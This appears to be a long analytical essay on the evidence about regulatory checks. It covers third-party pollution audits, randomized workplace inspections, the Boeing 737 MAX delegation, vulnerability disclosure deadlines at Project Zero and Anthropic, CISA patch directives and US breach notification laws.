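Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the particle limit. The colleges found that 59 percent did.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in about 29 of every 100 readings. The new system cut that by 23, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

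About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with the new audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. Most of it came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. An honest report would matter less to a British camera vendor, because OPSS has so far relied on advice.

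The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without remeasurement, for example, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor to report a lower figure. Yet Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015 and still had no on-site remeasurement in 2019, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). Two other states considered the reform and kept self-certification. In most industries with third-party audits, from company accounts to food safety, the audited firm still chooses and pays the auditor, and audits of AI developers could easily end up the same way.

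### More inspections, and more publicity

More frequent inspections had much less effect in the same state. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at some plants and required the regulator to choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator had already been visiting the plants it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year, while half of all plants got less than one visit a year. In the paper's simulations, inspections the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

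Random inspections did better in California. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 randomly inspected firms in dangerous industries with 409 similar firms that the state had not inspected. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 percent relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The margin of error for injuries was wide, from about 2 to 16 percent if the published bounds are on a logarithmic scale, as they appear to be.

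The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims because employers' safety logs can mislead. Inspectors often make a firm keep better records, so its logged injuries can rise even as the workplace gets safer. Levine (2012) told Congress that the improvement seemed to last at least five years, and called this kind of randomised study the "gold standard". A US Department of Labor review rated the evidence only "moderate". The study's researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to build the comparison group by matching.

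A later federal study was properly randomized and much larger, covering 13,251 workplaces, most with injury rates two to four times the national average. Being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over four years, just short of statistical significance, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. That understates the effect of an inspection, since a fifth of the chosen workplaces never got one and about a quarter of the others got one later. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 percent, or 2.4 injuries over five years. The government spent about $3,400 per inspection, or roughly $1,400 per serious injury prevented. Better targeting could have prevented up to twice as many serious injuries.

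The California results also suggest that firms don't always take precautions that would save them money. Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years, before counting what the employer spent on improvements. The average firm had 34 employees. Some of these firms had probably overlooked hazards that were worth fixing on financial grounds alone, and an inspector pointed them out.

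The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state counterparts inspect less than 1 percent of workplaces a year. In 2009, OSHA began to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. It did not announce the cutoff, so employers just above and just below it should have been alike except for the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) uses this similarity to isolate the effect of a press release on other workplaces.

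After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations, and fewer injuries too. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. Johnson's 2017 draft said at least 40, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but by either estimate publicity takes far less effort than inspections to achieve the same improvement.

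The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) reports that the improvement appeared only where unions were strong. Publicity seems to have worked because workers could use it to demand safer conditions or higher pay. The third parties that Mirai harmed had no such leverage over the camera makers. The press releases also reported what an inspector had found, whereas a vendor decides what goes on its own security page.

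### Hospitals that had to spend

Computer security has no experiment as good as these, and the closest evidence comes from American healthcare. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector*, compared what organisations spent before a security failure with what they spent in response to one. Organisations that spent in advance tended to have fewer later failures, but this link was weaker when they were under outside pressure. Temple MIS's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)* gives the sample as 2,386 organisations between 2005 and 2009, and suggests that organisations under a mandate may aim to meet the rule instead of studying their own threats.

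In one version of Kwon and Johnson's analysis, each additional unit of advance spending was associated with a 4 percent lower failure rate where the legal requirement did not apply, but only about a 1 percent lower rate where it did. For an organisation with no measured spending, the requirement was associated with a 79 percent lower failure rate. The law alone probably does not explain so large a gap, since the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern is what we would see if the law had already brought about the most useful precautions and left less for extra spending to improve, so the results do not show that forced spending is wasted.

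Other hospital studies give more reason to doubt that compliance on paper improves security. Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, studied 243 hospitals and found that compliance made no difference to security in those with mature security operations. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguish hospitals that adopt security tools "symbolically" from those that really use them. A regulator that counts tools would rate both kinds the same. In their data, hospitals with more security systems did not have fewer breaches, according to Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018).

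### A voluntary alternative

In May 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its voluntary Secure by Design pledge with 68 software companies as signatories. The pledge's seven goals include fewer default passwords, wider use of multi-factor login and a significant reduction in at least one class of vulnerability. Signatories promise a good-faith effort to show measurable progress within a year. They choose their own measures and publish their own results, and CISA can't penalise a company that falls behind.

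Some signatories reported real changes, but it is hard to tell which changes the pledge caused. Amazon's cloud business, for instance, signed the pledge and began to require multi-factor login for its most powerful accounts in 2024, but it had announced that plan in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed. No outside body has checked results across the signatories or compared them with similar companies that did not sign.

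Levine warned Congress about a related problem with OSHA's voluntary safety programme. Its members have far fewer injuries than their industries' average, but firms must already have a below-average injury rate to join. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods and the methods do nothing. After two years, some will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. They will look safer than other firms and seem to have improved. CISA's pledge has no such entry test, but companies that expect to do well have more reason to sign, and those that did well have more reason to publish their results.

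### Do approvals freeze security and shut out small firms?

Attackers change their methods faster than governments change rules, so a list of 70 vulnerabilities will become outdated. The FDA and the European car regulators therefore also require vendors to have a process for finding and fixing new flaws. The FDA has also updated its guidance, replacing the 2023 version in June 2025 (Morgan Lewis, *From Vulnerability to Violation*, 2025). It generally lets manufacturers install routine security patches without a new review, so that patients aren't left exposed while a patch waits for approval.

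This flexibility makes compliance harder to check. An inspector can test for a shared factory password in minutes, but judging whether a company's process for handling flaws is any good takes skill and time. A weak inspector will only check that the process exists on paper. For a regulator with few experts, a short list of testable requirements may therefore do more than an ambitious process rule, even if the list is always somewhat out of date.

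The objection about small firms is stronger, because approval is largely a fixed cost. S&P Global Mobility estimates that upgrading an existing model can easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features. A $1 million upgrade adds $5 per car if spread over 200,000 cars, but $500 if spread over 2,000. This penalises small product lines, whoever makes them, and the models dropped in Europe belonged to some of the world's largest carmakers. Hogg (2024) saw an opening for Chinese newcomers such as BYD. A start-up with modern electronics avoids the cost of converting old designs, though it must spread the cost of a security management system over fewer sales.

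Inspections after sale are easier on small firms than inspections before sale. In the California study, 4.4 percent of inspected firms had closed by 2006, compared with 5.6 percent of uninspected firms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But inspections after sale can't keep a dangerous design off the market, so they may come too late to prevent a rare catastrophe.

### When the company checks itself: the Boeing 737 MAX

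The 737 MAX went through a far more demanding approval than any camera or car. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane in 2017 but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. Boeing paid and managed them, as Gujarat's plants had paid their auditors. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, which a congressional committee later obtained, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

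Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor feature. It had promised airlines that pilots of the older 737 could switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per plane if they needed it. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but important FAA staff did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about the system.

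This problem was worse because the MAX was legally a modification of a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967. Parts of it therefore did not have to meet newer standards, including one for cockpit warnings. Regulation 155 ended the same kind of exemption for older car models in 2024, which is why it was so unpopular with manufacturers.

Delegating safety checks to manufacturers is not reckless in itself. The FAA could never employ enough engineers to check everything, and US passenger airlines went from 2009 to 2018 without a fatal accident while the agency relied heavily on delegation. But a long safe record is weak evidence that a new design is safe, and the fear of losses did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes, which together with the grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion.

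In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA a say in whom manufacturers appoint to these roles and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with the appointees' work. The FAA had already taken back the final safety check of each new MAX before delivery. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume those checks, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

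## Does publishing security flaws make vendors fix them faster?

Independent researchers look for flaws in other companies' software, usually without asking permission, and can publish what they find. Most industries lack this kind of outside inspection. A flaw can therefore become public even if no law requires the vendor to disclose it, and the researcher often sets a publication date in advance.

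A researcher normally starts by sending the vendor a private description of the flaw, often with code that demonstrates it. (Researchers can find where to send it in the vulnerability disclosure policies that British law now requires from device makers.) The vendor confirms the flaw, then writes, tests and ships a patch while the researcher keeps the flaw secret. Some researchers let the vendor decide when this embargo ends. Others set a deadline and publish the details that day even if there is no patch.

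A vendor without a deadline often has good reason to delay a fix. Suppose, as an invented example, that a month's delay saves it $50,000 in engineering time, with a 1 in 200 chance that attackers use the flaw that month and cost the vendor $2 million in lost business. The expected loss is $10,000, so the vendor saves money by waiting. If publication would raise the chance to 1 in 10, the expected loss would be $200,000, more than the delay saves. But the higher chance of attack that pressures the vendor also endangers users, so the threat to publish does the most good when researchers rarely have to carry it out.

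### Patching before and after publication

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested whether vendors fix flaws faster when the flaws are published. It followed 420 flaws from 2000 to 2003, using data from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT, a centre that coordinates reports between researchers and vendors. One flaw can affect several vendors' products, so the study had 1,429 vendor-flaw pairs.

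The researchers used a hazard model, which medical researchers use to study survival. For each day a flaw remains unpatched, the model estimates the chance that the vendor releases a patch that day. It then estimates how much that chance changes once the flaw is public, allowing for other differences such as severity. Unlike a simple average of patching times, a hazard model can include flaws that vendors had not yet patched when the study ended. It can also handle flaws that start out private and become public later.

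Publication made a patch nearly two and a half times as likely on any given day. If the daily chance rose from 1 to 2.5 percent, for example, the time needed to patch half of the flaws would fall from 69 days to 28. Arora and colleagues estimate that instant publication brings patches forward by about 35 days. But it also leaves users exposed while the vendor writes the patch, so it isn't necessarily the best policy.

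Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and they responded more slowly to flaws that CERT had not published. Vendors may have paid more attention to CERT because it was a respected publisher, or CERT may have chosen the flaws that mattered more.

The study's main weakness is that security researchers did not choose at random which flaws to publish. They may publish a flaw because attackers are already using it, in which case the vendor would have hurried anyway and the estimated effect of publication is too high. They may also publish because the vendor is stalling, which would make the estimate too low. A model can adjust for severity, but not for what a researcher privately knew about the vendor's plans.

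Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed data from 2001 to 2003 that Arora and colleagues had shared. In the raw data, vendors patched published flaws more slowly than private ones. The blog post suggests that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, it concludes that patches for private flaws took 35 percent longer than patches for published ones, or 63 percent longer in a later version of the model.

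This conclusion seems to misread the model. In a hazard model of patching, a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and the coefficient for private reports is positive. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source software are also positive, which matches Arora and colleagues' finding that vendors patch both faster. The post's average therefore means that vendors patched private flaws at a 35 percent higher rate than published ones. But the ratio fell each year. For a flaw of average severity, the printed coefficients imply that vendors patched private flaws at 2.8 times the rate of published ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Only the 2003 figure fits the original finding. The model fits the data poorly, so it does not refute Arora and colleagues, but it does not support them either.

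Laws may also speed up patching. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, used a similar method and found that vendors patched faster when there was legislative pressure. Vendors also patched flaws that let attackers read or alter data faster than flaws that let them disrupt a service. Like the earlier study, this one was observational, so something other than legislation may explain part of the difference.

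### Google's 90-day deadline

Project Zero (2019), a Google team that has looked for serious flaws in widely used software since 2014, has the best-documented deadline. It gives vendors 90 days to release a patch. In answers last updated in July 2025, the team says that its researchers had previously let vendors choose the date for more than a decade, and that many patches took over six months and some never came.

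By July 2025, vendors had patched 95.5 percent of 2,131 flaws before the team published the details. Subtracting the later flaws from the total gives a share of about 83 percent for the period before February 2015, when vendors had 90 days. Since then, a vendor that is nearly ready can get another 14 days, and the share has risen to 96.9 percent. The extension accounts for most of that improvement, because vendors patched 84.5 percent of the later flaws within the original 90 days.

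These are the programme's own figures, and it has no control group of similar flaws reported without a deadline. It also gives no average for the earlier, slower practice. Still, the change is large, and the team says one vendor doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy. The deadline probably explains a good part of the change, though vendors were also getting better at delivering updates for other reasons.

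Schoen, a member of the team, compared the average number of days that vendors took to fix flaws reported in different years:

| Vendor | Flaws reported in 2019 (average days to fix) | Flaws reported in 2021 (average days to fix) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 61 (71) | 11 (64) |
| Microsoft | 46 (85) | 16 (76) |
| Google | 26 (49) | 17 (53) |
| Linux | 12 (32) | 5 (15) |
| Others | 54 (63) | 14 (29) |
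| All | 199 (67) | 63 (52) |

The overall average fell by 15 days. If the mix of vendors had stayed as it was in 2019, the average would still have fallen by 14 days, but nine of those days come from "Others", a group that covers dozens of vendors and had only 14 flaws in 2021. The team may therefore have examined different products. The deadline was 90 days throughout, so the trend cannot show what happens when a vendor first faces one. Schoen adds that vendors may handle the team's reports faster than other people's because they know the team will publish.

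For browsers with public source code, Schoen could measure separately how long developers took to write a patch and to release it. Chrome's developers took an average of 5 days to write a patch and 25 to release it. For WebKit, the engine in Apple's browser, the averages were 12 and 61 days. A deadline therefore mostly puts pressure on testing and release schedules.

Patches can take even longer to reach users when one company's code goes into another's product. A chip maker may have finished a patch that a phone maker has yet to include. To shorten this delay, the team began a trial on 29 July 2025. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team announces the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis, who announced the trial, hoped that phone makers and others would then know to ask their suppliers for the patch.

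The trial also produced a public record of how long each fix takes. By 3 November 2026, Project Zero listed 57 reports from that year that vendors had dealt with and six more that were past the deadline without a fix. Five of those six concerned Google's own Pixel and Android products, and the oldest had been open for 231 days. The team seems to treat its employer like any other vendor, but publicity evidently doesn't guarantee a quick fix even from Google. For 46 of the 57 closed reports, the record doesn't show when a fix first reached a user's device, so it is hard to tell whether the trial has shortened the delay it was meant to address.

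### Deadlines for the users of software

A patch protects users only after they install it. Since 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has published a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, a binding directive, ordered civilian federal agencies to fix every flaw in the catalogue. The default deadline was two weeks, or six months for flaws with identifiers from before 2021. Agencies had to remove from their networks any product they couldn't fix in time. They also had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

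The security company Bitsight scanned more than a million organisations. The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* gives a median time to fix of 174 days for flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue and 621 days for others. The catalogue may not be the reason for much of that gap, because it lists only flaws that attackers are already using, and organisations have good reason to fix those first.

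Comparing federal agencies with other organisations is more informative, because anyone can read the catalogue but only the agencies have to meet its deadlines. Bitsight found that agencies were 63 percent more likely to meet them. About 40 percent of other organisations did so, which would put the agencies at around 65 percent. Agencies may differ from schools and small companies in other ways, but the result suggests that a binding deadline, even without a fine, gets more organisations to fix flaws on time than a public warning alone.

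This rule binds the users of software, not its vendors. CISA lists a flaw only when there is a clear remedy, usually a patch the vendor has already released. Vendors still face some indirect pressure, because an agency that has to disconnect a product may not buy it again. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that clears cloud services for government use, has also told cloud companies to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

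Users have recently been falling behind on fixes. CyberScoop reports that the more than 13,000 organisations in a Verizon study fully fixed only 26 percent of catalogue flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. Their median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Bitsight's median is much longer, but the two companies measured different organisations in different ways. The typical organisation in Verizon's study also had more catalogue flaws to fix, so a deadline may have done little to speed up those already short of staff.

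In June 2026, CISA replaced the directive with one that lets agencies defer lower-risk flaws and concentrate on the worst. Satter (2026) reported in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* that agencies now have three days to fix the most serious flaws.

### Does publication arm attackers?

Publishing a flaw can help attackers, and figures cited in CISA's 2021 directive give this objection some weight. Attackers had used fewer than 4 percent of known vulnerabilities, but of the ones they used, 42 percent were in use on the day of disclosure and 75 percent within 28 days. Many users have not installed a patch within 28 days. The 42 percent must include flaws that attackers found before anyone published them, so publication did not cause all of these attacks.

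Project Zero has long argued that its disclosure deadline makes little difference to attackers in the short run. Few of its reports come out before a patch, and each report usually describes only one of several flaws that an attacker would need. Anyone skilled enough to turn such a report into a working attack could probably have found another way in. Keeping the details secret after a patch does little to stop attackers, because they can compare the old and new code to work out what changed.

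AI has weakened the part of this answer that relies on attacks being hard to build. Silvanovich, writing for the same team in *Policy and Disclosure* (2026), says language models have cut the time from patch to attack so much that it is reasonable to treat it as zero. But AI has also weakened the case for secrecy, because if one model can find a flaw, another probably can, which makes an unpublished flaw less likely to stay unknown. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic reports that it already sees more cases of different people finding the same flaw.

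Both organisations have responded by shortening their deadlines. Google's team will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. It has also dropped the 14-day extension and the extra 30 days of secrecy that vendors used to get after releasing a patch. Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports it makes in January 2027.

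Vendors will have to fix flaws much faster. Of the 63 reports from 2026 that they had either closed or left open past the deadline by early November, they had closed 36 within 60 days and only 19 within 30. They had a 90-day limit, and some could have been quicker. But vendors told Google's Project Zero that an impossible deadline might make them stop trying to meet it. They also warned that engineers would fix flaws with a deadline before more dangerous ones without. Project Zero had already acknowledged that some vendors do this. Where this happens, faster fixes for published flaws overstate the gain in security, because some of the effort is taken from other repairs.

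Many open-source projects rely on volunteers and have little capacity to deal with reported flaws. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to such projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures that Openwall (2026) quotes. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. Even if all 629 were for flaws in the first batch, at least 967 of those 1,596 had no known patch after more than five months. Anthropic had also let some serious flaws pass its own 90-day deadline without publishing them, so its threat of publication was weaker than Google's. Because a deadline can change a vendor's priorities but doesn't add engineers, Anthropic's offers of draft patches and free tools may help these projects more than a shorter deadline will.

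On balance, disclosure deadlines still seem justified for products that can be updated automatically and whose vendors have engineers. For an old camera that will never get another update, publication mostly helps attackers, though it may persuade a few owners to unplug it.

### Flaws that nobody has found yet

A publication deadline works because it concerns a specific flaw and a named vendor. The vendor knows roughly what a patch will cost and knows that the researcher will publish the flaw if it does nothing. If publication would cost the vendor $1 million, any patch cheaper than that is worth releasing. A disaster that would cost the vendor $1 million but has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 justifies spending only $1,000 a year on prevention. A researcher can't use a deadline to make that disaster more certain, because nobody can threaten to publish a flaw that hasn't been found.

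Deadlines can still lead to some investment with wider benefits. A vendor that expects regular reports may build a faster release process, which will also help with flaws that nobody knows about yet. It may also decide that writing safer code is cheaper than continual patching. That second motive could become stronger now that AI finds so many flaws. Silvanovich says the team finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. But there is little evidence so far on whether vendors respond by preventing flaws or by hiring more people to patch them, and the studies of patching times can't show which they do.

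The pressure also depends on researchers examining a product. From 2019 to 2021, Microsoft, Apple and Google received 241 of the 376 reports Schoen counted. These companies have well-known brands to protect and the money for large security teams. The maker of an unbranded camera has neither, and few researchers are likely to spend weeks examining its product before attackers use it to build a botnet.

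## Did breach notification laws raise security investment?

Every US state requires organisations to tell people when someone has stolen their personal data. California passed the first of these breach notification laws in September 2002. Intruders had broken into a state data centre that held information about legislators, and its managers had kept the break-in quiet for two months (Murciano-Goroff, 2019, *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*). The law took effect in July 2003, other states followed from 2005, and by 2018 all fifty had one. Because the laws started at different times, researchers can compare states that had one with states that did not yet, which has made breach notification the best-studied disclosure duty in computer security.

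The laws apply to holders of personal data, only some of which are vendors. A camera maker must notify its customers if someone steals their account details, but not if its cameras join a botnet. If thieves use a flaw in a vendor's software to steal a hospital's records, the hospital must notify the patients. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* cites the legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, who think data security law fails because it concentrates on the targets of breaches instead of the companies that write vulnerable software. The studies therefore provide much more evidence about how companies respond to forced publicity than about how vendors design products.

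Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) explain in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* that notification could help in two ways. People can watch their accounts for fraud, which limits the harm from a breach that has already happened. They can also sue or take their business elsewhere, which gives companies a reason to prevent the next one. Only the second raises security investment, so a fall in identity theft after a law passes doesn't show that companies invested more, since consumers' own precautions may account for all of it.

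### Slightly newer server software

The most direct measure of investment is the age of a company's server software. Old versions contain known flaws, so age is a rough guide to how much attention a company gives to security, and it is visible whether or not the company ever reports a breach. Murciano-Goroff worked out the age of the server software at 213,810 companies, month by month, from 2000 to 2018. The data came from the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of old web pages, which keeps the software name and version that servers usually send with each page.

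California's law protected Californians wherever the company was based, so a national retailer in Ohio would make a poor comparison. The study therefore used local businesses such as restaurants, grocers and nursing homes, and left out the neighbouring states. That reduced the sample for this part to about 15,000 websites, all running Apache, the most popular server program of the time, which did not update itself.

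After the law, the Californian businesses ran software that was about 10 to 15 days (0.33 to 0.49 months) newer than it would otherwise have been, depending on how the study treated sites that hid their version. The software was about a year and a half old on average, and the paper's summary puts the reduction in age at 1.8 to 2.8 percent.

Such a small change probably prevented few break-ins. The study also found that companies whose software was 2.7 times as old had 18.5 percent higher odds of a publicised hack. It reports this as the increase for each extra month, which is a mistake because the model uses the logarithm of age. By the same model, software that is 2.8 percent newer goes with odds about half a percent lower. The law may have done more if companies that updated their servers also took other precautions, but the data can't show whether they did.

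The paper reports a larger effect at companies with 250 or more employees, whose software became 6.6 to 7.9 percent newer, but this finding is too doubtful to rely on. Although a larger effect is plausible, because large companies have more to lose from bad publicity, the printed estimates are inconsistent. In the main version of the analysis, software became 0.33 months newer across all companies, 0.49 months newer at smaller ones and 1.53 months newer at larger ones, when the overall figure should lie between the other two. If the sign on the extra effect for larger companies is a misprint, the estimates are consistent in all three versions, with larger companies making up about 15 percent of the sample. In that case, larger companies' software became slightly older.

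The study found no clear effect among nearly 14,000 websites using Microsoft's server software. But those servers reveal only their major version, so the study would have missed newly installed patches.

### Hospitals that encrypted their data

Many of the laws don't require notification if the stolen data were encrypted, on the theory that the thief cannot read them. This gives companies a reason to buy encryption in particular. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, tested the effect on 4,325 hospitals from 2005 to 2008.

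The share of hospitals using encryption rose from 38 percent before the law to 52 percent after it in states with a blanket exemption, and from 50 to 54 percent in states without one. The exemption therefore seems to have added about 10 percentage points. In states that excused hospitals from their notification laws altogether, the exemption made no difference to encryption, as we would expect if it caused the extra increase elsewhere.

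Encryption did not reduce publicized data losses. In an average year, 1.9 percent of hospitals had a publicized data loss, and hospitals with encryption were 0.4 percentage points more likely to have one than similar hospitals without it. Hospitals at greater risk may be more likely to buy encryption, so Miller and Tucker also looked only at the encryption that the exemptions had encouraged. The estimated increase was then 1.5 percentage points.

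The extra losses came mainly from missing equipment and fraud by insiders. Encryption does little to stop fraud by an employee who is allowed to read the files, and staff may take less care of a laptop they believe is safe. In 2006, for example, a thief in Detroit took a laptop holding 28,400 patients' records from a nurse's car. The data were encrypted, but the nurse had kept the username and password with the computer.

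The study counted losses, not the harm they caused, so it doesn't show that hospitals should stop encrypting. Losing an encrypted laptop is much better than losing one that anyone can read. The survey behind the study also asked only whether a hospital used encryption, not how widely. But the exemption clearly moved money towards encryption, which qualified for it, and there is no sign that hospitals became more careful in other ways.

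### Did identity theft and breaches fall?

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used Federal Trade Commission data from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average. Kesari used about twenty years of the commission's data and found a similar fall of 5.6 percent after a state's first law. Kesari used synthetic control, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft rates had followed the same path before the law.

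Kesari also estimated the effect of individual provisions, which states often added later:

| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Companies must notify people (a state's first law) | −5.6% |
| They must also notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| They must also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| They must notify people within a fixed time | −9.3% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
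| The duty covers encrypted data if the thief also has the key | −11.5% |
| The duty covers breaches that the company considers harmless | +4.9% |

Regulators and credit agencies may make better use of a notification than most consumers do. The large effect for encrypted data also fits the hospital study, since this provision closes the loophole that exempted the nurse's laptop in some states. The increase in the last row is harder to explain. People who receive many warnings might ignore the important ones, or they might report more of the identity theft that was happening anyway, though Kesari sees little evidence for the second explanation.

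The exact ranking deserves little weight. Each figure is an average across states, some of which moved in the opposite direction, and Kesari's summary gives no margins of error. For the fixed time limit, the comparison states were also a poor match for the adopting states before the change.

Vaaler and Greenwood found no significant change in the number of breaches or of stolen records after a notification law took effect. They studied all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019, using a public list of breaches kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a Californian non-profit. The result held whether or not the law let consumers sue, and whether a hacker or a careless employee had caused the breach.

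These results seem imprecise given their standard errors, although Vaaler and Greenwood call them precise. Their best estimate for the number of breaches is a fall of 4 percent, with a margin of error from a 24 percent fall to a 21 percent rise. For the number of records, the margin of error runs from a 71 percent fall to a more than fourfold increase. The study therefore can't rule out a fall as large as the ones Romanosky and Kesari found for identity theft.

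In 2024, another team applied difference-in-differences to individual firms instead of state totals and found significantly fewer breaches after the laws. Breaches fell more among firms that relied more on sensitive customer data. The team also found signs of investment, as firms under the laws were more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

### Why the studies disagree

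Part of the disagreement comes from the years each study covers. Vaaler and Greenwood also found a significant fall in identity theft from 2005 to 2010, but no significant fall from 2005 to 2019. The first laws may have had an effect that later faded. Their breach data also start in 2005, two years after California's law took effect and the same year as eleven others. Without earlier data, they could not measure the effect of those twelve laws, and the first laws may well have had the largest effect.

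Another problem is deciding which companies a law affects. An Ohio retailer with Californian customers had to notify them of breaches from 2003, so Ohio's own law in 2006 changed less for it than for a retailer with only local customers. A study that treats the first retailer as free of any law until 2006 will underestimate the effect, as with the spillover from British device rules. The restaurants and nursing homes in Murciano-Goroff's study avoid most of this problem, but they also hold less personal data than a bank or an online shop.

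The most serious problem is that a notification law changes the share of breaches that become public. Suppose a state has 100 breaches a year and 40 become public. After a law passes, companies take more care and have only 80 breaches, but they have to disclose 60 of them. The public count rises by 50 percent even though breaches fall by 20 percent, so a researcher with only the public count would conclude that the law had backfired.

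Vaaler and Greenwood checked for this problem because fourteen states began to publish lists of breaches during their study. They repeated the analysis with healthcare breaches, which are mostly drawn from federal records, and again without any breach reported by a state attorney general. Neither version showed a significant change. These checks address the new lists, but not the breaches that journalists learn about only because a company had to write to thousands of customers.

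This bias usually makes the laws look worse than they are, so a study that finds a fall despite it is somewhat more credible. Exemptions can have the opposite effect, since a company that decides a breach was harmless may never report it. Identity theft figures have a similar weakness, because many victims never tell the authorities and a notification may prompt more of them to do so.

Server software is the only measure here that doesn't depend on reports, and it improved only a little. Together, the studies are most consistent with a modest reduction in harm, some of it because consumers protected themselves.

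### Do customers punish a careless company?

If customers leave after a breach, companies have a strong reason to prevent one. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examines whether customers left Home Depot, a US home improvement chain, after its 2014 breach. Criminals stole 56 million of its customers' card numbers over several months that year. The company apparently learned of the theft only when the journalist Brian Krebs wrote about it that September.

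The study used debit card sales from 302 stores over 20 weeks. Angry customers can switch easily only if a competitor is nearby, so the study compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, the main rival, with the 114 that were farther away. Sales in the two groups did not diverge after the news. The result was the same for other distances and for stores of different sizes.

The finding is weaker than the title suggests. The margin of error for sales runs from a fall of about 16 percent, which a retailer would certainly notice, to a rise of about 19 percent. Customer visits are a better test because they rule out a fall of more than about 5 percent. The comparison would also miss any loss of customers that affected both groups of stores equally. Still, Home Depot warned investors about legal and repair costs but not about losing customers.

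Investors don't seem to react much either. In *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2019 review that puts the usual short-term loss in market value at 0.3 percent. Miller and Tucker cite a larger estimate from a 2004 analysis of 225 breaches, in which companies lost 2.1 percent of their market value within two days.

The direct costs of a breach can be large in absolute terms but small relative to revenue. *Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) cites a total of more than $550 million for the Home Depot breach and an earlier one at Target. Even that combined total is less than 1 percent of Home Depot's revenue in a single year, about $83 billion.

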